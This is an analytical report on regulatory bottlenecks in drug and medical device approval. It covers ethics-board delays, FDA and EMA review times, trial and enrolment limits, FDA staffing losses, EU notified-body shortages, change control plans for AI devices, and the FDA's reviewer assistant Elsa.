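Some delays come from problems that software might catch before a board sees the application. Relias Media's *Quality Improvement Project Reveals Reasons for Long IRB Approval Process* describes a project that linked long reviews to jargon in consent forms, weak descriptions of data security and unclear information about payment. Emily Rodriguez, who led the project, said researchers could prevent such problems by seriously reviewing their own protocols first.

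*Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* (2025) tested how well Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ChatGPT-4o and Microsoft Copilot could check the information sheets that researchers give to participants. Each system answered 32 standard questions about whether the documents in six clinical trial applications met British standards, and two reviewers rated the answers without knowing which system had written them. Claude was the most accurate and found more departures from the guidance. Six applications are too few to show how often an AI would miss a serious problem, but all three systems are now well behind the best available.

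*Development of application-specific large language models to facilitate research ethics review* (Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues, 2025) proposes AI models built specifically for ethics boards. People would still make critical decisions, and the paper calls for pilot studies to test whether the idea works. In the interview *Chat-IRB*, a member of that team says the uses could range from screening applications and writing summaries to more substantive tasks.

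The objection to going further is that the central decision is moral. Suppose the kidney molecule might harm a few of its first patients but help thousands of later ones. No published standard settles how much risk is acceptable, and the people who bear that risk are owed a decision from someone who can be held accountable for it. US rules also require human board members to make the decision. Researchers can test an AI's reading of a consent form against written guidance, but they have no validated measure of how well boards protect participants, so they couldn't easily show that an AI would do as well.

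This objection still allows AI to check that an application is complete and consistent while people decide whether the study should go ahead. For example, it could flag a protocol that calls for six blood samples when the consent form mentions four. If such checks halved the 33 days that Mount Sinai's full-board studies spend outside the ethics office, the median would fall from 73 days to about 57. The reduction would probably be smaller, since some of those days go to sponsors and other reviews. The number of studies a board could review would rise only to the extent that the checks saved its members time, because they would still have to read each risky protocol and meet to discuss it.

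## How much of the time to a new drug belongs to the regulator?

Getting a new drug approved takes roughly ten to thirteen years from the start of laboratory work. The FDA's review of the application to sell it takes about one of those years, and clinical trials take up most of the rest. But the FDA also decides what those trials have to prove, which affects how long they take.

### From the laboratory to approval

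*Drug Development* (Sertkaya and Berger, 2024), a study for the US health department, estimates how long each stage takes on average. Companies often begin one stage before the previous one has finished, so the third column gives the time until the next stage starts. In that column, the figures for Phases 2 and 3 come from applying the study's method to its overall averages.

| Stage | Length in months | Months until the next stage | Share of drugs that go on |
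|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal work | 31.2 | 31.2 | 68.0% |
| Phase 1 | 27.8 | 16.6 | 60.2% |
| Phase 2 | 34.0 | 27.2 | 35.9% |
| Phase 3 | 38.0 | 25.9 | 65.5% |
| FDA review | 16.2 | 16.2 | 88.3% |

The third column adds up to 117 months, or nearly ten years. FDA review accounts for 16.2 of those months, or 14 percent. The agency's own share is smaller, because the review period includes time that companies spend answering its questions.

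In the first stage, a team looks for a compound that works, improves it, and tests it on animals for toxicity and dose. The team then asks the FDA for permission to begin human trials. The trials can start 30 days later unless the agency objects, provided an ethics board has also approved the study. Getting permission to start therefore takes up very little of the total time to a new drug.

The trials get larger with each phase, averaging 51 participants in Phase 1, 235 in Phase 2 and 630 in Phase 3. A typical drug goes through two or three Phase 3 trials. If the results are good, the company submits a marketing application, and the FDA has 60 days to decide whether it is complete enough to review.

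The FDA's target review times come from its agreement with the drug industry, *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*. PDUFA is the law under which drug companies pay fees towards the agency's reviews. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the FDA aims to decide on a new molecule within 10 months of the end of the 60-day check, or within 6 months if the drug has priority. Priority review is for drugs that would significantly improve treatment of a serious condition. That makes the targets about 12 and 8 months from submission, and the FDA aims to meet them in 90 percent of cases.

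If the FDA turns an application down, it sends a letter listing the problems. The company can fix them and resubmit, and the FDA then aims to decide within two or six months, depending on how much there is to review.

The European Medicines Agency works at a similar pace. It allows up to 210 days to assess a standard application, not counting the time the company takes to answer questions. The European Commission then takes up to about two months to issue the formal decision. The whole process usually takes a little over a year.

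### Where the years go

IQVIA (2026), a company that runs trials and sells health data, puts the 2025 median time from the start of Phase 1 to approval at 10 years. Sertkaya and Berger's averages, which rest on older data, imply about seven. IQVIA's annual figures can change after publication. It first put the 2024 figure at 9.3 years, and a year later at 8.9.

Taking the 10 years as given, the time for a drug under standard review divides up roughly like this:

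| Kind of time | Months out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Trials: setting up, enrolling, treating and following patients | 83 |
| Gaps between trials | 20 |
| First FDA review | 12 |
| Repeat cycles after a refusal, averaged over all applications | 5 |

The estimate for gaps starts from the 17 months that IQVIA (2025) reported for 2024. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) found that gaps grew by three months in 2025. The figure for trials is the remaining time.

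Enrolling patients probably takes more than half of the trial time. The median enrolment time was 16.3 months in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). At that pace, enrolment for three consecutive trials would take 49 months, though enrolment times differ a lot between phases.

The figure for repeat cycles averages many drugs that have none with a minority that lose a year or more. According to FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*, 76 percent of priority applications and 68 percent of standard applications filed in fiscal year 2024 won approval in the first cycle. If each of the other 32 percent of standard applications took the company nine months to fix and FDA six months to review again, the delay would be 15 months for each, or about five months averaged over all standard applications. Repeat cycles may therefore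 explain why Sertkaya and Berger's average review takes 16 months when the standard clock is 12.

The FDA sometimes refuses a drug because of problems at the factory rather than with the drug itself. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026), a law firm's summary of the proposed agreement for 2028 to 2032, describes new meetings before and after factory inspections to deal with such problems sooner. The FDA could also extend its deadline once, by three months, to let a company fix defects. The extension would miss the original date but could avoid a refusal and a second review cycle.

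Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with AI, has been through the stages that AI speeds up most. Chancellor (2024), in *AI's Potential Must Reconcile With R&D And Regulatory Bottlenecks*, says AI cut the drug's timeline from six years to two and a half. Insilico dosed the first Phase 3 patient on September 9, 2026. According to the company's announcement, the lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well.

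That estimate is about what the length of the trial would suggest. Phase 3 trials for this disease typically follow each patient's lung capacity for a year. If enrolment takes the median 16 months, the last patient will finish after 28 months. With four months for analysis and an FDA-style review of 8 to 12 months, approval would come after 40 to 44 months. An instant decision by the regulator would save up to a year, but patients would still wait more than two and a half years for the trial and its analysis.

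### Is 45 percent of it "dead time"?

In April 2026 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said that 45 percent of the time between a Phase 1 trial and the marketing application is "dead time" spent on paperwork and other administrative tasks, according to Axios' *FDA to use AI to track clinical trials in real time*. Healthcare Brew reported that he meant periods when "there is no ongoing clinical trial".

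IQVIA's figures don't support a share as high as 45 percent. Without the FDA's review and repeat cycles, about 103 of the 120 months remain, and gaps of 20 months are 19 percent of that. Even in 2022, when gaps peaked at 32 months, the share was about 31 percent. To reach 45 percent, the gaps would have to total 46 months.

IQVIA measures the time between trials, so it may miss the months a company spends preparing its application after Phase 3. If preparation took a full year, dead time in 2025 would rise to about 31 percent. A broader definition that also counted slow periods within trials could bring it to 45 percent, but some of the "dead" time would then fall during trials.

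The number may have come from the industry. In pharmaphorum's *Leveraging AI agents to eliminate ‘white space’ in clinical trials*, an executive at Medable, which sells software for trials, cites the same figure from an unnamed study. That study defined white space as the time between completing a trial and reaching the next phase or regulatory submission.

The best evidence for long gaps comes from the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, which examined drugs approved between 2008 and 2018. *Characterizing White Space in the Quest to Drive Development Speed* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2021) reports that 82 percent of programmes without expedited review had a gap between Phase 2 and Phase 3, averaging 17 months. In the other 18 percent, the phases overlapped. If the gaps after Phase 1 and Phase 3 were as long, the total would be about 50 months and Makary would be about right. But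 Tufts could not reliably measure the gap after Phase 1, and IQVIA's total suggests that the other gaps are much shorter.

Makary also said that dead time had grown from 25 percent to 35 and then 45 percent, according to Xtalks. Tufts did find that the average gap before Phase 3 grew from 12 months in 2008–2013 to 21.6 months in 2014–2018. The trend since then is less clear. IQVIA's figure fell by almost half between 2022 and 2024, then rose again.

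Companies use some of the time between trial phases to analyse results, choose a dose, raise money and plan the next trial. They may also have to work out how to manufacture the final version of the drug, which can take months or years. Some of the delay involves regulators. One company told Tufts that it spent four to five months on exchanges with them and then on settling its Phase 3 plan. Several executives thought that companies asked regulators for more advice than they needed.

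If those four to five months are typical, they bring the time spent dealing with the FDA to about 17 months out of 120, not counting repeat cycles. AI could plausibly shorten many of the other tasks, such as cleaning data and drafting reports, without any change in how the FDA works.

### What the FDA asks trials to prove

The regulator probably affects the timetable most through the evidence it requires. Suppose the kidney molecule has reached Phase 3. If the FDA accepts a fall in inflammation after three months as proof of benefit, the trial can follow each patient for three months. If it requires evidence that fewer patients' kidneys fail within three years, follow-up takes 33 months longer. The added time is almost three times the length of a standard FDA review, although the agency might spend the same number of hours reading either application.

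The standard of proof also determines how many patients a trial needs. For a trial that compares the average result in two equal groups, a common approximation is

patients per group = 16 × (σ / δ)²

where δ is the improvement that the drug produces and σ is the spread of results among patients. This gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5 percent significance level. If the improvement is a quarter of the spread, the trial needs 256 patients per group, or 512 in all. At 30 patients a month, enrolling them takes 17 months.

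A trial of a drug with twice the effect needs only 128 patients, who could enrol in a little over four months. This is the arithmetic behind Amodei's hope that better drugs will have faster trials. But if the FDA insisted on a 1 percent significance level, the trial would need about 49 percent more patients and, at the same pace, take that much longer to enrol them.

For years the FDA generally expected two successful Phase 3 trials. It has since cut the usual requirement to one, according to *FDA Says First 'Real-Time' Clinical Trial Is Underway* (2026). Companies often run the two trials at the same time, so dropping one may do more to reduce cost and the number of patients needed than to save time. It could still speed up enrolment where both trials would have competed for the same patients.

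The FDA can sometimes stop requiring a type of trial. Epstein and Niazi, writing for the Petrie-Flom Center, give the example of biosimilars, which are near copies of complex biological drugs. Laboratory comparisons with the original can be so detailed that a trial of the copy's effectiveness adds little, and the FDA has increasingly accepted this. The same argument doesn't apply to a drug with a new target, because there is no proven original to compare it with.

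The FDA is responsible only for the time that its requirements add to trials. Companies, doctors and insurers would want to know whether a drug worked even if no law required companies to find out. The added time is hard to measure because nobody can easily tell how long trials would take without the requirements.

### Could the FDA handle more applications?

So far AI has not produced a surge of new drugs for the FDA to review. The agency approved 53 novel drugs and biological products in 2025, according to The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*. Companies launched about that many in the US each year, on average, over the previous five years.

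There is also no sign of a surge in trials. Companies worldwide started 5,318 trials in 2024, almost the same number as in 2019, Drug Store News reports. Muscara and Noll (2026), in *Annual Completed Clinical Trials Report*, counted 4,364 trials that finished or reached their main measurement in 2025, 11 percent fewer than the year before. The number of applications to begin human trials would be a more direct measure, but the FDA leaves these applications out of the workload figures in its performance report because no review goal covers them.

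The IQVIA Institute expects 70 to 80 new drugs to launch worldwide each year over the next five years, compared with 79 in 2025. It bases this forecast on drugs already in late-stage trials and on past success rates, so the forecast doesn't account for any improvement in those rates. Leaving out drugs that AI has yet to discover is less likely to make the forecast wrong, because few of them could reach the market within five years.

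The FDA has meanwhile lost many of the people who would handle a surge. Its drug centre had a net loss of 1,093 employees in fiscal year 2025, after gaining 259 the year before, and its biologics centre lost 224 (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA's drug and biologics centers report steep drop in headcount*). At its 2024 rate of growth, the drug centre would need more than four years to replace the employees it lost.

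Some of those who left the FDA will be hard to replace, however fast it hires. Many managers with decades of experience took early retirement, PharmaVoice reports. The FDA has said it is hiring over 1,000 people, but in November 2026 it still had more than 1,000 open jobs (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). It also lacks a permanent leader. Makary left in May, and Sara Brenner became acting commissioner for the second time in December (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*).

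Even so, the FDA has mostly met its deadlines. According to the performance report, the agency met all ten of its review goals for applications received in the 2024 fiscal year. Many of those decisions were due in the summer of 2025, after the largest cuts had begun, so this is fairly good evidence that reviewers coped.

The report's early results for 2025 are weaker evidence. The FDA was on course to meet eight of ten goals and had a perfect record on standard applications for new molecules. But the agency counted on September 30, 2025, when no standard application for a new molecule received that fiscal year had reached its 12-month deadline, so none could have been late. The FDA Group cites an Endpoints News analysis that also found the agency met nearly all its deadlines, but the analysis covers only drugs approved in 2025. It therefore leaves out drugs still under review at the end of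 the year, including any that were overdue.

Delays seem more likely to show up in the advice the FDA gives companies before they apply. Late advice can delay a trial by months without affecting the official review time. BioCentury's *FDA staffing exodus degrading oversight* (2025) reports that departures were slowing contacts with the agency and worsening its guidance on early- and mid-stage drugs, especially at small companies. Most interviewees were anonymous, and many had an interest in faster service. The FDA met 24 of 31 goals for meetings and other procedures in 2025, according to its preliminary figures, compared with 25 of 32 in 2024, so the problem at least partly predates the cuts.

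Suppose the FDA receives 100 marketing applications a year and has the staff to decide 110, a load ratio of 0.91. If applications doubled and staff grew by 20 percent, it would receive 200 and could decide 132, a load ratio of 1.52. The backlog would grow by 68 applications a year, and after three years a new application would wait about 18 months before its review began. To keep up, reviewers would have to spend 34 percent less time on each application.

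That assumes reviewers work only on marketing applications. They also advise companies, oversee trials and assess changes to drugs already on sale. If marketing applications took up only 30 percent of their time, doubling them would raise the total workload by 30 percent, and the load ratio would be 0.98. The FDA could keep up, but with little slack. However, more marketing applications would normally mean more trials to oversee and more drugs to monitor. If all this work eventually doubled too, the load ratio would be 1.52 again.

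The FDA would probably not let applications wait 18 months, because its agreement with industry commits it to deadlines. It might instead put off meetings, examine applications less closely, or refuse more of them in the first review cycle and deal with the problems later. A refusal counts as meeting the deadline, even if it delays the drug by a year.

Fees give the FDA an advantage over a journal that relies on volunteers. In the 2019 fiscal year, a company paid $2.6 million for an application with clinical data, and the fee has risen since. But doubling applications would not double the FDA's fee income, because most of it comes from annual charges on drugs already on the market. The agency's power to collect fees expires in September 2027 unless Congress renews it. The proposed new agreement keeps the present review timelines, according to *PDUFA VIII*, a summary by the trade association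 MichBio.

The FDA also needs time to hire and train reviewers once it has the money. KFF Health News' *FDA’s Drug Approval Team Copes With 700 Unfilled Jobs* reported about a decade ago that candidates often accepted other jobs while waiting for the FDA to make an offer. New reviewers then have to learn the work, often from experienced colleagues, who have less time to review drug applications themselves.

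### Would patients, trial sites or money run out first?

Marketing applications can't double until companies have completed enough trials to support them. Chancellor estimates that the industry can run around 1,000 Phase 3 trials a year, but this is closer to the number companies already run than to a limit. Slides published by ITIF, a Washington think tank, show roughly 950 to 1,330 Phase 3 starts a year over about a decade. The industry has therefore already exceeded Chancellor's estimate by about a third, and might start still more trials if it had more drugs worth testing.

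According to Sertkaya and Berger's figures, about 58 percent of drugs that enter Phase 3 win approval, and each drug that enters has an average of 2.66 Phase 3 trials. That works out to about 4.6 trials per approved drug, counting the trials of drugs that failed. At that rate, the 79 new drugs launched worldwide in 2025 would account for about 360 trials a year. Most other Phase 3 trials presumably test new uses for existing drugs or compare them with competing drugs.

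Doubling the number of new drugs would require about 360 more Phase 3 trials. If companies had been starting 1,000 a year, the total would be about 1,360, slightly above the highest year in ITIF's range. That looks achievable. Ten times as many new drugs would need about 3,600 trials, far beyond anything the industry has done.

Patients could become scarce sooner. Counting failed drugs, each approved drug takes about 5,300 trial participants over the three phases, so another 79 drugs a year would need about 420,000 more participants annually. Common conditions have plenty of potential volunteers, but several AI-discovered drugs for lung scarring or a rare cancer could easily compete for the same few thousand patients, and each additional trial would slow the others.

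Enrolment is already getting slower. The median enrolment time rose from 14.9 months in 2024 to 16.3 in 2025, although IQVIA (2026) attributes this largely to a higher share of cancer trials. Investigators and coordinators at the hospitals and clinics that run trials also face more complex protocols, often without more staff. Sites can hire and new ones can open, but a hospital needs trained staff before it can enrol anyone. Duke-Margolis (2026) says some other countries have been more systematic than the US in making trials cheaper and faster, so part of the expansion might happen abroad.

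Paying for the trials is a further obstacle. Trials cost about $310 million per approved drug in 2018 prices, on Sertkaya and Berger's figures, including trials of drugs that failed. The FDA's fee is tiny by comparison. Trials for another 79 approved drugs a year would cost the industry around $25 billion annually. Companies would find the money if they expected to earn it back, but they might not expect to if ten similar drugs were competing for the same market.

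Which shortage comes first depends on whether AI produces more drug candidates or better ones. If it produces many more candidates that fail as often as today's, companies will need more patients, trial sites and money for each additional application, and these are likely to run short before FDA review capacity does.

Better drug candidates would give the FDA more applications to review. If every drug that entered Phase 3 succeeded, the same trials would produce 53 percent more applications. If each drug also needed half as many Phase 3 trials, the same number of trials could support three times as many applications. The number of reviewers could then become the binding limit, especially if the FDA has not replaced the staff it lost.

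## Could medical device regulators absorb many more applications?

The FDA could probably absorb a moderate rise in device applications. It authorises far more AI-enabled devices than it did a few years ago, and decisions take only slightly longer, if at all. Europe's experience is less reassuring, because a rule change left it short of reviewers even though there was no surge in new devices.

### Three routes to the US market

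Medical devices include scanners, pacemakers and software that helps doctors diagnose patients. Many of the simplest can be sold without FDA review. Most others take one of three routes, described in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026).

The most common type of application by far is the 510(k), in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate. De Novo review is for new kinds of device that have no predicate but pose only low to moderate risk. High-risk devices need premarket approval (PMA), for which the company must provide evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

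The table covers applications from the fiscal year that ended in September 2024, the latest for which FDA has decided nearly all cases. The figures come from FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026).

| Route | Applications received | Target | Decisions that met it | Average days with the FDA | Average total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 3,554 | 95% within 90 days | 98.8% | 75 | 144 |
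| De Novo | 78 | 70% within 150 days | 98.6% | 121 | 248 |
| PMA | 69 | 90% within 180 days | 96.9% | 171 | 320 |

The PMA row includes major changes to approved devices. Its target and times exclude three applications that went to an outside advisory panel, because the FDA allows 320 days for such applications. The De Novo target rises to 80 percent for fiscal year 2026 and 90 percent for 2027.

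The FDA's targets exclude the time a company takes to answer the agency's questions, which is why the average 510(k) takes 144 days when the target is 90. Decisions also aren't always favorable, and the FDA granted only 29 of the 72 De Novo requests it accepted for review that year.

Approval can come long after the first formal decision. According to MedTech Dive (2026), high-risk devices approved in the first half of 2026 had waited 599 days on average, up from 402 a year earlier, though a few very slow cases raised the average.

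A 510(k) submission often needs no clinical trial. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial that followed patients forward in time. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* found prospective testing for 33 of 717 devices. Makers more often test this software on scans that hospitals already have.

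Review takes up a larger share of the total time when a product doesn't need a long trial. Suppose a company spends 12 months building software that measures kidneys on scans and testing it on stored images. An average 510(k) review would add 4.7 months, or 28 percent of the total, compared with about a tenth for a drug. If AI cut the company's work to three months, review would make up 61 percent, and halving the review time would cut the total by almost a third. But the FDA could not halve the review time by itself, because companies spend nearly half of those 4.7 months answering its questions.

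### Is the FDA keeping up?

The FDA received 3,966 510(k)s in fiscal year 2025, 12 percent more than the year before, and the average total time to a decision was 141 days, slightly less than in 2024. That average may rise a little once the 98 cases still undecided in June 2026 are decided. The number of pending 510(k)s stayed between about 1,520 and 1,580 in the last four counts. It should have kept growing if the load ratio had been above 1.

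We can't tell from these figures how much spare capacity the FDA has. In 2025, it made 40 percent of its decisions within 85 days of FDA time and 80 percent within 90, so about two-fifths of all decisions came in the last few days before the deadline. Reviewers may be working at full capacity to meet it, or they may have no reason to finish sooner.

The FDA ran short of capacity to review devices during the pandemic, when its device staff also had to handle a surge of requests for emergency use of tests and equipment. The number of 510(k)s that had already used more than 90 FDA days rose from 10 to 189 in a year. It peaked at 202 and later fell to 23, but the recovery took several years.

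Device review showed some signs of strain in 2026. MedTech Dive reports that 510(k)s cleared in the first half of the year took about 156 days on average, seven or eight more than a year earlier, although the number of clearances was on course to rise by only 2.5 percent. The FDA had cut thousands of jobs in 2025, so reduced capacity may explain more of the delay than growth in applications does.

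The agency's agreement with the device industry also sets a goal for average total time, which counts both the agency's time and the company's. For 510(k)s the goal fell to 112 days in fiscal year 2025, well below the actual average of 141, though the official measure leaves out some extreme cases. According to *MDUFA VI vs. MDUFA V*, a comparison by the consultancy Innolitics, the next agreement would reset the goal to 128 days in 2028 and lower it to 112 again only in 2032. That suggests neither the agency nor the industry expects decisions to become much faster soon.

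### The growth of AI-enabled devices

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries up to the end of June 2026. Alshahrani found that annual authorisations rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025, growth of about 35 percent a year, and that 96 percent of all entries came through the 510(k) route. The list includes new versions of the same product and ordinary scanners with some AI built in, so it overstates the number of separate AI products.

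Growth may have slowed since then. The FDA authorised 181 AI-enabled devices in the first half of 2026, only 3 percent more than in the first half of 2025. The FDA adds some devices to its list late, so the 2026 count may still rise.

Decision times for these devices show no clear trend. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* reports a median of 134 days for a 510(k) among devices authorised up to June 2024. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) gives 151 days for 2024, and Innolitics' *2025 Year in Review* gives 142 days for 2025. The three studies used different samples, so small differences between their medians mean little.

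The FDA's radiology office, which handles about three-quarters of AI-enabled devices, has slowed slightly. Its average total time for all 510(k)s rose from 135 days in fiscal year 2023 to 150 in 2025, while the average across all device offices stayed about the same. The office received only 4 percent more applications in 2025 than in 2023, so volume alone probably doesn't explain the slowdown. Applications needed slightly more rounds of review, and both the FDA and the companies took longer over them, so they may have become more complex.

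AI-enabled devices still made up only about a tenth of the FDA's device authorisations in 2025, when Emergo by UL, a consultancy, counted 3,238 510(k)s, 27 De Novo grants and 41 new PMAs. If AI-enabled authorisations kept growing at 35 percent a year for five years and everything else stayed level, the total would rise by 36 percent, which the FDA might be able to manage with more staff.

But the increase would not be spread evenly. Radiology accounted for 254 of the AI-enabled devices authorised in 2025, about half the number of 510(k) submissions (506) that the radiology office received in the fiscal year. If the number of AI-enabled devices grew at the same rate, the office's caseload would nearly triple. The FDA could not easily move a specialist in hip implants to reviewing image-reading software.

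Outside reviewers may not help much. The FDA lets accredited private organisations carry out the first review of some devices. BCG, a consultancy, found that this cut the median time from 114 days to 29 for conventional devices, but only from 134 to 115 for devices with AI. Companies may send their simpler products to outside reviewers, so the real reduction could be smaller for both types.

### How Europe ran short of reviewers

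In the EU, private organisations called notified bodies assess all but the lowest-risk devices and issue the certificates that makers need to sell them. After a French company was caught filling breast implants with industrial silicone, the EU replaced its rules with the Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017.

The regulation required more clinical evidence and moved many products, including much medical software, into higher risk classes. Products already on sale also needed new certificates, while every notified body had to requalify under stricter standards. In Naito's constraint, V × L ≤ C, the EU raised the work per case (L) and cut the capacity (C), and a common deadline bunched the cases together.

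More than 50 notified bodies worked under the old rules in the late 2010s. When the new rules took effect in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic, only 20 had qualified under them. About 22,800 certificates issued under the old rules were still valid in 2022, and three-quarters of them were due to expire between January and May 2024.

By October 2022 the notified bodies had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates, according to the European Commission's January 2023 proposal to postpone the deadline. A certificate typically took 13 to 18 months. The notified bodies expected to have issued about 7,000 by May 2024, less than a third of the number needed.

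Manufacturers were partly responsible. They had applied for far fewer certificates than they needed, which more reviewers could not have fixed, and notified bodies complained that many applications were incomplete. The FDA has had some success in reducing incomplete applications. After it began requiring a standard electronic template for 510(k)s in October 2023, the share it turned back at the first check fell from 20.5 percent to 5.4 percent, although the check itself also changed.

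In March 2023 the EU moved the deadline to the end of 2027 for the highest-risk devices and the end of 2028 for most others. To qualify, makers generally had to apply by May 2024 and sign an agreement with a notified body by September 2024. The EU also dropped a rule that would have forced unsold stock off the market.

The postponement did more to avert the immediate crisis than the extra capacity did. The notified bodies' forecast implied about 260 new certificates a month. At that rate they would have replaced all the old certificates by about the middle of 2029, so the new deadline required them to work only a little faster. Capacity also grew, with 36 notified bodies by early 2023 and about 50 by 2025. The last deadline is still two years away, so it is too early to say the backlog has gone.

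Renewals could create another backlog. Certificates last at most five years, so renewing 22,800 of them would require about 380 decisions a month, more than the notified bodies were making in 2023. A renewal should take less work than a first certificate, though. In December 2025 the Commission proposed replacing the five-year limit with periodic checks.

The effect on patients is harder to measure. In a 2022 survey by MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, about half of the companies planned to drop some products, and about half were giving the EU lower priority for new launches. The association wanted looser rules, and the survey recorded plans rather than actual withdrawals. Children's heart specialists also warned that they could lose catheters used on newborns, which sell in such small numbers that makers may not find certification worth the cost, even with shorter queues.

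### Software that changes after approval

Companies may sell the same artificial hip design for years, but they may want to retrain AI software every few months. In the US, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission. Monthly retraining could mean 12 submissions a year, each taking nearly five months.

A predetermined change control plan avoids this by letting the FDA approve specified updates in advance. The company describes each planned change, explains how it will test the new version and what result counts as a pass, and assesses the risks. Under the plan, the company can release an update without another submission only if the update passes its tests.

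Suppose the maker of the kidney software plans four updates over two years, two to retrain it on more scans and two to support one more brand of scanner each. Assume that each update would need its own 510(k) unless the original submission included a plan for it, and that including the plan would add 40 days to the original review and increase the work involved by half.

| | Four separate submissions | One plan |
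|---|---|---|
| 510(k)s, including the original | 5 | 1 |
| FDA work, in ordinary reviews | 5 | 1.5 |
| Wait for the first version | 144 days | 184 days |
| Wait for each update after testing | 144 days | none |

The plan saves the FDA 70 percent of the work and gets each update to hospitals almost five months sooner, but delays the first version by 40 days. The saving depends on the company making the updates. If it makes only one, the FDA does 1.5 reviews' worth of work instead of 2, and if it makes none, the FDA has done half a review's worth of unnecessary work.

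Almarie and colleagues found plans in only 16.7 percent of the AI-enabled devices they examined from 2024. The FDA did not publish its final guidance on these plans until December of that year, so more companies may use them now.

Even if every company used these plans, the effect on the number of applications would be limited. Alshahrani grouped versions of the same product and reduced the 1,614 entries to 1,195 devices, so about 26 percent of the entries were repeat versions. Plans could have replaced only some of those. The larger benefit may be that companies make updates they would otherwise have skipped to avoid a new submission.

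A plan can't cover a new medical purpose, such as using the kidney software to diagnose cancer. It also can't cover unforeseen improvements or give a company open-ended permission to let its software keep learning. The changes must be specific enough to test, and the updated device must stay within the limits that made the original acceptable. Changing the plan itself usually requires another submission.

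These conditions are hard to meet for a general medical chatbot, because an update could change its answers to questions that nobody thought to test. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reports that, as of September 2026, the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI. The agency was still asking for public comments that autumn on how to evaluate such devices.

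The first devices of a new kind may need De Novo review, which takes about 100 days longer than a 510(k) on average, but each could then serve as a predicate for later 510(k) applications. This has already happened with earlier kinds of AI. Alshahrani found that 22 of the 40 AI-enabled devices authorised through De Novo review had opened new product categories, in which the FDA later cleared 181 devices through 510(k).

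## Can regulators decide faster without accepting weaker evidence?

Regulators can probably decide somewhat faster on the same evidence, but changing what trials have to prove would save the most time. Whether that weakens the evidence depends on the drug and on what replaces the trial.

Proposals for speeding up drug regulation address different limits. An AI assistant that saves reviewers work lets the same staff decide more applications. Showing the regulator results as they come in, or moving an application to the front of the queue, shortens the time to a decision, though the staff may have just as much to read. Only a change in the required evidence can make trials much shorter or let them enroll far fewer patients, which also saves money.

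### Saving reviewers' work

In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa. It can summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels and write code for databases. The FDA says staff also use it to speed up reviews of trial protocols and to choose which sites to inspect. At first, staff had to supply the documents themselves. Version 4.0, released in May 2026, can search data that the agency has merged from more than 40 systems, according to Athni (2026), in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*.

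The best-known evidence that AI saves reviewers time is an anecdote. The law firm Loeb & Loeb quotes an FDA reviewer who said AI did in minutes what used to take three days. In Makary's version, reported by PharmaVoice, AI cut the work from two or three days to six minutes.

Even if the anecdote is accurate, the effect on a whole review depends on how much of the work AI can help with. Let p be that share, and let c be the fraction of the old time that the assisted work still takes, including the time to check the AI's output. Then

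remaining work = 1 − p × (1 − c)

If a review takes 100 working days and AI almost eliminates one three-day task, the work falls by only about 3 percent. If AI helps with 30 percent of the work, and that part takes a third as long as before, including time spent checking the AI's output, the total work falls by 20 percent and the same staff can handle 25 percent more applications. In the earlier example of a surge in applications, reviewers had to spend 34 percent less time on each. To save that much at the same rate, AI would have to help with about half of the work.

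Checking Elsa's output may take up much of that time. In July 2025 CNN spoke to six current and former FDA employees, three of whom had found Elsa helpful for tasks such as meeting notes and summaries. But three also said that it invented studies, according to Gizmodo. One employee called anything they had no time to double-check "unreliable". The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system* reports that Jeremy Walsh, then the agency's head of AI, acknowledged the problem, but RAPS reported the FDA as saying that Elsa can't hallucinate. The FDA has since changed the underlying model and upgraded Elsa several times, so these complaints may be out of date. Human experts still verify its output.

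The FDA does not seem to have published any measurement of Elsa's effect on review times. Bilodeau (2026) writes in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the number of AI uses the agency reports rose by 148 percent between 2024 and 2025, but this figure doesn't measure hours saved. Athni writes only of potential time savings, and warns that correcting AI errors could make reviews longer.

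Time saved by reviewers could also be hard to detect. If the FDA has ten months to decide, reviewers who finish a task early may turn to other applications or to advising companies, and the decision still comes in the tenth month. To measure the saving, the agency would have to record how many hours its staff spend on each application.

Badly organised applications create some of the reviewers' work. Maurer (2025), in *The FDA’s AI ambitions depend on better data practices*, notes that applications can exceed 100,000 pages, and that one trial may record "nausea" where another records a "gastrointestinal disorder". FDA cancer reviewers once spent months making criteria comparable across a group of similar drugs. Maurer wants the FDA to require trial plans in a standard digital format. Her company works on such plans, so she has an interest in the proposal, but a common format would save work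 whether or not reviewers used AI.

Vid Desai, formerly the FDA's chief information officer, thinks submissions are growing in volume and complexity faster than AI can help. He estimates in *Insider Views on the FDA's Evolving Relationship with AI* (Borfitz, 2026) that submissions doubled over the past 20 years and will probably double again in the next 20. At that rate, a one-time gain of 25 percent in throughput would absorb about six years of growth, or fewer if AI-designed drugs made submissions grow faster.

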